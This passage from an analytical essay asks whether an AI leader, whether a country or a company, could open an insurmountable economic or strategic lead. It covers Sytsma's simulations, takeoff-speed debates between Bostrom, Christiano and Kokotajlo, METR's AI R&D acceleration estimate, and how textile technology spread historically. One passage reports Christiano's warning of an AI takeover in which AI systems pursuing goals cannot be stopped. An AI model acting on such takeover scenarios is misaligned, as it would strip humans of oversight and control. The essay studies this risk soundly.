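The technology and deployment gaps both shrink under the values Sytsma uses to represent a "scaling wall", where progress in AI stalls. λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625. If both gaps start at 0.5 and investment is fast, the leader starts with 2.7 times the follower's income. At first, catch-up reduces the technology gap by 0.125 a year, while learning from deployment adds only 0.025. The leader's income is 1.19 times the follower's after ten years and 1.03 times after twenty.

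In the diverging case, which represents the flywheel, both λs are −0.2, so a technology gap alone would halve in three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, which makes the left side 0.81 and the right side 0.04. From the same starting point, each gap at first loses 0.1 a year to catch-up and gains 0.45 a year from the other gap. The gaps double roughly every year, and because they are logarithms, each doubling squares the ratio. The income ratio goes from 2.7 to 7.5 after one year and 58 after two, and it passes 100 a few months later.

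That calculation gives the leader all the chips it can use, and it would soon run out. Once hardware is scarce, deployment can't run ahead of it, and a second condition decides the matter:

β · μ > λx · (λh + μ)

The loop now runs from income to hardware to deployment to better technology and back to income. μ also appears on the right because a hardware lead raises income, and some of that income buys more hardware, which offsets part of the natural decay λh. Sytsma's flywheel case has μ = 0.1 and λh = −0.2. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gaps still diverge. But if the hardware gap also starts at 0.5, the leader needs about eight years to reach a hundredfold income gap, compared with a little over two when chips were plentiful.

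Scarce hardware can also turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. In the case Sytsma calls a "stable gap", all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware the gap would grow, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce hardware it shrinks, since 0.01 is less than 0.015, but so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve. A chip shortage protects the follower only as long as the leader can't invest a little more of its income in hardware, because raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would make the lead grow again.

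When hardware is plentiful, slow investment, by contrast, delays the effect on income but does not prevent divergence. Neither condition depends on the size or length of the head start. A bigger head start makes every later gap bigger, but it cannot turn a shrinking lead into a growing one. This is a problem for the four-premise argument, which begins from large early advantages, because in Sytsma's model even a small head start grows if the feedback is strong enough, while a head start of any size shrinks if the feedback is weak.

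### What the simulations produced

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times over twenty simulated years. In about 21% of the runs, the gaps converged. In about 28%, they diverged but the income gap stayed below a hundredfold, and the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. In the other 51%, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's.

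| Length of the head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The share of converging runs stayed between 20% and 24% throughout, as the conditions imply. Longer head starts only shortened the distance the diverging runs had left to cover.

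A hundredfold gap after twenty years means that the leader has grown about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output. The follower would need about 156 years to reach the leader's current income if it grew at 3% a year, but less than seven if its economy doubled every year. The simulations record only ratios, so they do not show how long the follower would take.

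Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx, meaning that better AI sped up the leader's own AI research. Sytsma labels all of these as involving an intelligence explosion, but self-reinforcing progress may not have been the main cause of the gap in every case, since a run with a λx of 0.01 and a powerful flywheel also gets the label. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and only two on the flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI so quickly nearly always runs short of chips.

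In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that runs with self-reinforcing research took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, though some took only three. The median without it was about 14.5 years.

### What happened when the follower intervened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the process after noticing it. In each run that had ended in a hundredfold gap, the follower adopted the policy when the leader's income reached five times its own and kept it in place until year 20.

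One policy, full-stack denial, targets both the leader's research and its hardware, for instance through controls on advanced chips and data-centre supplies. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by two-fifths, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other policy, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms. It cuts β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak version of each policy makes changes half as large, and the strong version makes changes one and a half times as large.

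| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing research | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the runs that reached a hundredfold gap anyway, strong denial delayed it by an average of 1.3 years where research was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years where it was not. The last column is based on only about 80 runs, so a different result in a few of them would noticeably change its smaller figures.

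Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several links of one loop, and the loop fails if their combined strength drops below the threshold. Self-reinforcing research needs no other link. But denial also does poorly in that column because the policy is mild. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx in the sample reaches 0.50. If λx is 0.30, strong denial lowers it to 0.24, and the technology gap's own doubling time lengthens from 2.3 years to 2.9. A policy that cut λx by 0.30 would give very different figures. Sytsma's simulations cannot show whether any follower could achieve a cut that large, particularly against a leader that makes its own chips.

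When the follower used strong denial early, it avoided a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the runs with self-reinforcing research, roughly twice the share as when it waited for a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. The runs without self-reinforcing research fit that conclusion less well, because strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and delay mainly made weak and medium denial less effective.

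Sytsma also warns that it may become too late to respond effectively, but the equations show only that acting late delays the follower's catching up and leaves it poorer in the meantime. Neither condition for divergence depends on the size of the gap, so a policy strong enough to reverse the feedback would bring even a very large gap back towards equality if the follower could sustain it. It would become too late only if the leader used its advantage to stop the follower from carrying out the policy at all, and the model leaves out that possibility.

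### How much weight the result can bear

The 51% is the share of parameter combinations in which an AI leader becomes a hundred times richer than its rival, not the probability that this will happen. Sytsma chose the range of values for each parameter. For β and ρ, which have no historical precedent, the ranges run from no effect to a very strong one, and the report presents this as a way of exploring possibilities.

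The headline figure depends most on the range assumed for λx, which the simulations can't determine. They draw λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws are positive and therefore diverge whatever the other parameters are. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5% of the runs with a negative λx. With every other range unchanged, the headline figure would be near 5% if we assumed that followers always catch up on technology, at whatever speed, and nearly 80% if we assumed that AI research reinforces itself.

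The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast for the leader alone, which adds three times the original rate. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speedup remains as a lead after the follower has copied what it can. Multiplying 0.25, 0.5, 3 and 1.4 gives 0.53.

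That product is how much the gap would widen each year. In the model, however, λx multiplies the existing gap, so a λx of 0.5 widens the gap by 0.5 a year only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that point, the gap widens more slowly than the estimate implies. When the leader's technology is 100 times as good, the gap widens by 2.3 a year, enough to multiply the ratio between the two technologies by ten annually. The model therefore produces its largest gaps in a range where the evidence behind the parameter no longer applies.

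The quarter that survives copying is also a guess, and the real share depends on how laboratories behave. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several laboratories whose AI helps to build its successors. The laboratory with the strongest internal feedback gradually pulls ahead if they all keep their improvements to themselves. When improvements pass between them, the feedback operates across the whole network. AI research could then strongly reinforce itself worldwide while λx, which measures only what the leader keeps, stayed near zero.

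Growth in these runs is also far outside what the surveyed economists expect. If the leader grew at 7% a year, the top of their interval, and the follower at 1%, the bottom, the ratio would a little more than triple in twenty years. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, which removes the weak links that make Jones and Tonetti's acceleration so slow. In an appendix, Sytsma drops that assumption and finds that divergence can still happen, but that the feedback through deployment is weaker as long as human work remains important. Sytsma also assumes that the AI stays under its owners' control, and leaves out alliances and third countries. The gaps are in income, and Sytsma does not claim that a richer power could coerce a poorer one.

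The most consequential simplification may be that catch-up does not strengthen as the gap widens. Each λ is constant, so a follower a hundred times behind closes the same fraction of the gap each year as one 10% behind. In reality, a large gap leaves the follower more to copy and gives it more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up intensified with the gap, fewer combinations would diverge, and gaps that grow without bound in the model would instead level off at a very large but finite size.

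The size at which the technology gap settles depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap widens. Suppose the gap adds to its own growth at a rate of 0.1, the value Sytsma uses to illustrate an intelligence explosion, and catch-up removes *c* times the square of the gap each year. The gap stops growing when it reaches 0.1/*c*. If *c* is 0.02, it settles at 5, and the leader's technology is about 150 times as good as the follower's. If *c* is 0.05, it settles at 2, and the leader's technology is about seven times as good.

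## Whether slow maturation protects the followers

In Sytsma's simulations, a leader usually takes about ten years or more to become a hundred times as rich as its rival. That seems like plenty of time for the rival to catch up, and many people doubt premise 3 because they expect the technology to mature slowly.

Suppose a technology takes ten years to pass from its first useful stage to its finished form, and the follower is six months behind. The follower reaches each stage six months after the leader, so at any given moment the two have nearly the same technology. If the same work took six weeks, the leader would finish before the follower had started. Carl Feynman made an early form of this argument in 1997, when he objected that engineers would have to go through many generations of machines, though he gave no figure for the lag.

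### The length of a takeoff and the lag between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter for a reading group, he estimates from past technological races that the leading project is usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would therefore probably involve only one project. A takeoff lasting decades would leave time for many, and one lasting months or a few years could involve either one project or many.

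He also noted that two takeoffs can overlap and still leave one project far ahead, because progress may speed up along the way. Suppose the leader's capability grows a hundredfold in 24 months, and the follower takes the same path one month behind. Growth could be steady, with capability after *t* months equal to 100^(*t*/24), or it could accelerate, with capability equal to 1 / (1 − 0.99 · *t*/24).

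| Months since the leader began | Leader's capability divided by follower's, steady growth | The same, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| 18 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 23 | 1.21 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 1.21 | 5.1 |

The takeoff lasts two years in both cases, and the projects overlap for 23 of the 24 months. The accelerating race is the closer one for the first nineteen months, so observers would have little warning. Under acceleration, the first doubling takes a year, but more than two doublings occur in the last month. The average speed of a takeoff is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the leader will be at the end.

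### Christiano's picture of shared progress

Grace's summary includes a dissent by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. In his view, a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it has a reason to sell the technology, which becomes more useful as more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

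One reader objected that a project might only have to match the world's armies. Christiano replied that a thousandfold increase would still leave the project smaller than those armies. His figures depend on the project's starting size. A firm that already spends a hundred billion dollars a year needs only a hundredfold increase to reach the same ten trillion.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he thought such a jump unlikely. Kokotajlo (2019, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*) recalls hearing him say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People who cite Christiano for this view expect continuous growth across many projects that trade with and copy one another, so that some rival is always only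 slightly behind.

Christiano's recent forecasts are much more alarming. At the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He saw "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years and added that AI systems able to build their own successors could cause rapid acceleration (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that if developers do not slow down, there is about a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year.

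That would be the kind of rapid change for which he made an exception in 2014. By a takeover he means a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and nobody can stop them, according to the opening of his first lecture, quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He is not predicting that one developer will subdue the others. He also sees a good chance that very powerful systems, or the techniques behind them, would leak or be stolen if their developer held them back. The followers could then stay close behind the leader and still lose their independence to the AI.

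### Kokotajlo's thirty years

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted Christiano's slogan for the sake of argument and set out to show that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo begins by imagining wars between forces from different periods. He compares their strength using Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. He thinks Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of about 1910. His evidence is that new warships and aircraft made older ones nearly useless, and that small, advanced nations regularly defeated large empires.

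This is more plausible for a battle than for a war. Germany in 1939 imported much of its fuel and raw material, and the oil wells and steelworks of 1910 could not have kept its army supplied for long. When a reader raised this problem, Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe first and rebuilt its supplies from there. The colonial cases are also mixed evidence. Readers of Grace's summary pointed out that the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru had help from epidemics and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered in a later comment that an AI could find local allies too.

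The warships also illustrate the case for protection. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched its own in 1860. Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany launched its first battleship of that type in 1908. Each new design made the world's older fleets obsolete, but a rival launched its own version within about two years. Kokotajlo acknowledges that no great power ever held the thirty-year lead over the others that he describes.

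He then divides the thirty years by the speed of change. If the world changes ten times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead should be enough. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough.

The division is valid only if everything that turns a lead into power speeds up by the same factor. Suppose new weapons take weeks to design but still take a year to build in quantity. A leader four months ahead in design will finish its arsenal when the follower's is already two-thirds complete, a much smaller advantage than thirty years of better weapons.

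Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure that helps here. She asks how many "years of progress", at the old human pace, a field makes in one calendar year. She applies it to physical technology, since some people expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world. A lag can be converted into the same unit:

lead in years of old progress = lag in calendar years × years of progress per calendar year

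The result may be large for software and small for factories at the same time, so a single multiplier for the whole world can be misleading.

It also exposes an arithmetic slip in Kokotajlo's scenario. He imagines the leading companies "going quiet", with the first a year ahead of the second. Spying, sales and leaks then cut the lead to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But he assumes progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, which makes six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead therefore meets his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast, in the upper half of his range.

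### How a project can lead without doing most of the research

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to explain how one project could get years ahead while the rest of the world does far more research. In the model, each project innovates at some rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each innovation. Every project can use everything public plus its own secrets, so the project with the largest hoard knows the most, even if the others together innovate many times faster.

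Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 innovations a year, the other nine make 10 each, and everyone publishes half. Each year 51 innovations become public. The leader also has its 6 secret innovations, for a total gain of 57, while each follower has 5 secret ones, for a total of 56. Kokotajlo is therefore right that the leader can stay ahead of every follower, even though the nine together produce 90 innovations to its 12.

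But the lead is tiny. After ten years the leader has 570 innovations and each follower has 560, a difference that a follower needs about two months to make up. The lead becomes substantial if the leader stops publishing while the others keep publishing. Each follower then gains only 50 innovations a year to the leader's 57, and after ten years it is about seventeen months behind. If the nine followers pooled their secrets, each would gain 90 a year and leave the leader far behind. Kokotajlo expects such a coalition to be hard to form, and says that if it succeeded, it would amount to another single project.

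Secrecy also costs money. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind kept working while losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, so a project could live on investors' money for about five years. In the discussion that followed the essay, Christiano objected that firms sell access to their inventions because the payments fund further inventions, so a firm that refuses to sell gradually falls behind those that do.

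Kokotajlo came to accept part of this. In an economy growing as fast as the slogan implies, backers rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later, unless their own wealth kept pace. He suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the boom and spending the revenue on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

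### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The toy model leaves out the argument's central feedback loop, in which projects with more innovations make new ones faster. Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that adding it would make the leader's gap grow even more quickly. In early 2021, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew that conclusion because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time.

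Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year. The project is three years ahead. If both start finding 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the project less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project keeps its discoveries secret and relies only on its own, the cars stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, though the distance between them grows. Public research is like a strong wind that blows on both cars. If it provides 90% of the first car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

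The effect can be calculated for a simple case. Let *s* be the share of each project's acceleration that comes from its own discoveries, and suppose progress becomes *M* times as fast. If the gap in ideas grows *s* times as quickly, in percentage terms, as the pace of progress does, it ends up *M*^*s* times as large. The time lead is then *M*^*s* / *M* times what it was. For a leader that starts three years ahead, this gives:

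| Share from own discoveries | Lead when progress is 10 times as fast | Lead when progress is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 months, worth 3.8 years of old progress | 17 days, worth 4.8 years |
| 30% | 7 months, worth 6 years | 6 weeks, worth 12 years |
| 50% | 11 months, worth 9.5 years | 3.6 months, worth 30 years |
| 100% | 3 years, worth 30 years | 3 years, worth 300 years |

If a decisive lead means thirty years of progress at the old rate, a tenfold acceleration produces one only when nothing useful is public. A hundredfold acceleration produces one when at least half of the progress is private. With the one-year head start in Kokotajlo's scenario, that share would have to be about three-quarters.

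If all progress is public, speeding it up does not help the leader, because the leader's lead in calendar time shrinks by the same factor as the lead Kokotajlo thinks it needs. Faster progress helps the leader only to the extent that the leader's own discoveries cause it, so the outcome depends heavily on whether knowledge spreads.

A reader of the review thought the correction did not undermine the essay's main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that gradual progress could still end in a decisive advantage, but he thought the mistake had overturned his core argument. In his view, the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because shared progress makes a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that the takeoff is distributed among many projects. He still defended converting thirty years into 0.3 to 3 years, and the claim that leads of that length are reasonably common. When another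 reader asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single corporation. That corporation would be in a better position than the leader in the table's 30% row, where both projects draw on the same sources and differ only in when they start. If it hoarded 30% of *all* relevant research, its followers would also move more slowly, because they could not use that share of the world's progress.

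### How fast AI research is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

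If AI research moves at twice its old pace, a follower six months behind is missing what used to be a year of progress. At three times the pace, it is missing a year and a half. Recent AI research moved far faster than nineteenth-century technology, so Kokotajlo's threshold of thirty years does not apply here. Nobody knows how many years of recent AI progress would make a lead decisive, and that may depend more on how attack compares with defence than on the size of the lead.

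METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

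The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. When Patel (2026) interviewed him alongside Kokotajlo in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, followers have more time, but how much that helps them still depends on how far behind they are and how sharply progress accelerates near the end.

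### Whether one company could outgrow the world

A single company's lead has to last long enough for the company to build an industrial base. In an appendix to the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson works out how long that would take.

The company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It now controls nearly all high-quality cognitive labour. But production also needs factories, machines and robots, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. The company cannot simply buy more than that, because even a trillion dollars a year, which is more than the American government spends on physical capital, would be far too little.

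The company has to use machines to build more machines before a rival develops comparable AI. Davidson generously assumes it starts with $1 trillion of capital. It then needs nine doublings, to $512 trillion, to have more than the rest of the world combined has now. If its monopoly lasts nine months, its capital has to double every month. If the monopoly lasts nine years, doubling every year would leave it just short if the rest of the world's capital grew by 3% a year, to about $522 trillion.

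The starting sum matters less than one might expect, because a company with a tenth as much capital, $100 billion, would need about twelve doublings instead of nine. This would delay it by little more than three months if capital doubled monthly, but by more than three years if capital doubled yearly.

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AI could do all human work, so he would bet against a company managing nine doublings in nine months at that stage. He later added that the more relevant moment comes after AI has rapidly improved its own software, when it might design industries that grow much faster. He thinks this makes the scenario more plausible but still unlikely, since the company would also have to keep the government from intervening.

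Slow growth protects followers only if their lag is short compared with the time the leader's capital takes to double. A follower nine months behind would be safe from being outgrown if capital doubled yearly, but not if it doubled monthly. A follower ten years behind with yearly doubling would be in as much danger as one ten months behind with monthly doubling.

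## Whether knowledge spreads fast enough

A follower's lag depends partly on how quickly it can learn what the leader already knows. In Kokotajlo's corrected argument, that speed determines whether faster progress helps the leader. A technology involves several kinds of knowledge, and some spread much faster than others.

### What a follower has to acquire

The easiest thing for rivals to learn about a new technology is that it is possible. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better when it uses more computing power on a question, it published a graph of this effect. Davidson writes in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals still had to work out the method, but they knew that it could work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model within months.

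Published principles, in papers, patents and manuals, explain how a technology works. Tacit skill is what practitioners have learned by doing and never written down, such as how to adjust a machine so that the thread doesn't snap. Artefacts are working examples that a follower can use, copy or take apart. A follower with all three still needs capital and institutions to use them.

| What the follower acquires | British textile machinery | AI |
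|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that it can be done | Cheap British cloth on sale abroad | Published test results |
| Published principles | Encyclopaedias and spinning manuals | Research papers |
| Tacit skill | Mechanics and mill workers who emigrated | Researchers who change employers |
| Artefacts | Smuggled machines | Downloadable models, or answers bought from a rival's model |
| Capital and institutions | Metal-cutting tools, mills, investors | Chips, electricity, data centres |

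### Britain's attempt to keep its machines at home

Britain tried to block several of these channels for more than a century. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery. From 1749 it was a crime to entice a worker in any British or Irish manufacturing trade to go abroad. The export ban for the cotton, steel and iron trades covered parts, models and plans as well as whole machines, according to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal. Half of any fine went to whoever brought the case. Parliament repealed many of these laws in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

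Some smuggled machines were of little use. In 1783 a spinning mule, then among the most advanced machines for making fine yarn, reached Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague tried to assemble it and failed, although about eight years earlier he had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a simpler machine. Jeremy concludes that a new technology had to come with a mechanic who understood it. Once a country had adopted it, drawings or sample machines were enough to pass on later improvements.

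The jenny had arrived in the same way. Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774, and by the following spring he and another builder, Christopher Tully, had jennies to show in Philadelphia. James Hargreaves had patented the machine in England only five years before. Tully's version was already close to the best jennies that English spinners used in the nineteenth century.

Other machines took longer. Richard Arkwright's water frame dates from 1769, and William Pollard applied for an American patent on a version of it in 1790. Pollard's frame included two later English improvements but apparently had only two pairs of rollers instead of Arkwright's four, so it could not draw out the fibres nearly as well. The American patent for a device that stopped a power loom when the shuttle jammed came 18 years after the British one.

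Knowledge was hardest to contain when people carried it. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder, and he later set up cotton spinning in Rhode Island. French agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered workers high wages. The recruits' employers then used contracts, debts and a passport system to keep them in France, but sent some back to England to fetch the latest machines and more workers.

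Smugglers exported the machinery itself. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's later research, describes them loading heavy machines at major ports and mentions that they could buy insurance. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to show that the export controls became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

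The contradiction arose partly because some British firms wanted to export. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained that the ban sacrificed the interests of machine makers. To reduce unemployment, Parliament exempted one group of tools, the cards used to comb wool.

Engineers and manufacturers disagreed about how much protection the export ban gave. In 1824 a parliamentary committee asked them what the French needed to copy British textile machines. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay thought drawings from an encyclopaedia would be enough. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk thought a copyist needed a full-sized machine, not just a model. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, believed that the French had the machines but could not get them to work. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay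 overrated his foreign rivals, who did not yet have the precision metal-cutting tools he had developed.

The laws may well have delayed some followers, but there is no way to know how quickly the machines would have spread without them. Even with the laws in force, the Americans got the main machines within about five to twenty years. Britain had time to profit from its lead, but the machines spread much too fast for it to keep a monopoly.

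Davidson cites estimates that Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Over those four centuries, its economy grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than the world's, and more than half of the period came before the first cotton mills. In 1900, other countries still produced over nine-tenths of the world's output, and the American economy had overtaken the British one.

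He uses the figure to suggest how much AI might raise the United States' share of world output, which is now about a quarter. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would exceed 70%. The British record only weakly supports this, because Britain started from almost nothing, took centuries, and never came close to producing more than the rest of the world combined.

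### Followers that caught up and followers that fell behind

Japan opened to trade in 1858 and replaced its old regime in 1868, yet raw materials and other primary products still made up four-fifths of its exports in 1883. Over the next thirteen years, the share of manufactures tripled to around 60%, where it stayed until the Second World War.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, trace this sudden change to books. They searched library catalogues for technical works in 33 languages and found that, in 1870, 84% were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese translators could at first translate little of this material because their language had no words for the new machines. The government produced a large technical dictionary and paid for translations on a huge scale,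 and by 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

To test whether the books made a difference, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the vocabulary of each industry's manuals matched that of British patents. A close match suggests that the industry had a lot to gain from British methods. In Japanese industries with a match one standard deviation closer, exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster, but only once the translations existed. The pattern is weaker in places that used one of the four main European languages and, on average, absent elsewhere.

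Other Japanese reforms were also maturing in the 1880s, so the timing alone proves little. But railways and modern banks reached many countries that did not industrialise, and those reforms don't obviously explain why the industries closest to British patents did best. Juhász and colleagues call access to technical knowledge in one's own language a necessary but not sufficient condition, and the knowledge had been public for decades before most of the world could read it.

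By 1910, Japan's modern textile mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills produced 98% as much. The figures for China were 79% and 66%. Japan, the most successful non-Western follower, started with no modern mills and took about forty years to nearly match Britain's, some 140 years after the first British machines.

Many countries did much worse. Output per head in Britain was roughly five times as high as in Mali in 1800, although the early figure is a guess from West African data. Today it is about 25 times as high. Mali has lacked the capital, reliable electricity, suppliers and experienced managers listed in the last row of the table. Its low wages also mean that replacing a worker with a machine saves less money. Secrecy can't explain the gap, since anyone can now look up how a cotton mill or a power station works.

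Access to a technology is therefore a poor measure of catching up. *Technology Diffusion* (2022) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri compared 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that new ones now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people use them has widened.

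The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks this second kind of spread decides which great powers rise. Technologies such as electricity raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised around them, so he expects the country that adopts them most widely to pull ahead, even if they were invented elsewhere. Before the First World War Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more from industrial technology because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in several branches of electronics, yet the United States used computers more widely.

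If Ding is right, inventing a technology first is a weaker advantage than premise 1 suggests, and a follower might overtake the leader by using the technology better. But a country that is slow to adopt it could still fall behind, because a leader ahead in both invention and use would open the kind of deployment gap that drives divergence in Sytsma's model.

Copying weapons may have become harder. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are now so complex that seeing or even stealing a design helps a country trying to catch up much less than it once did. Before 1914, Germany could match British battleships quickly because its civilian industries already had most of the skills needed. A stealth fighter requires special materials, engines and software, and experience in making them work together, and other industries don't supply most of these. China's J-20 entered service in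 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and for years it flew with Russian engines.

A delay of twelve years was still short enough to prevent an American monopoly, but if technology moved ten times as fast, the same delay would span 120 years of progress at the old rate. In 2025, Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about whether copying would speed up along with everything else.

### Davidson and Kokotajlo on copying a much faster leader

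Davidson's case for diffusion starts with trade. In his hyperbolic model, larger economies grow faster, but countries that trade freely behave like one economy. If every country got advanced AI at the same time and all except the United States traded freely with each other, their combined economy, with three-quarters of world output, would grow faster than America's, with a quarter. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. By his rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have 50.5%, and would lose their majority if any one of them left.

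He then asks how a leading country would stop its technology from reaching the others. American AI companies would have vast amounts of machine thinking to sell, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are abroad. The companies would profit most by combining the two, for example by having American AI teach workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the robots they built next, would then be in Germany.

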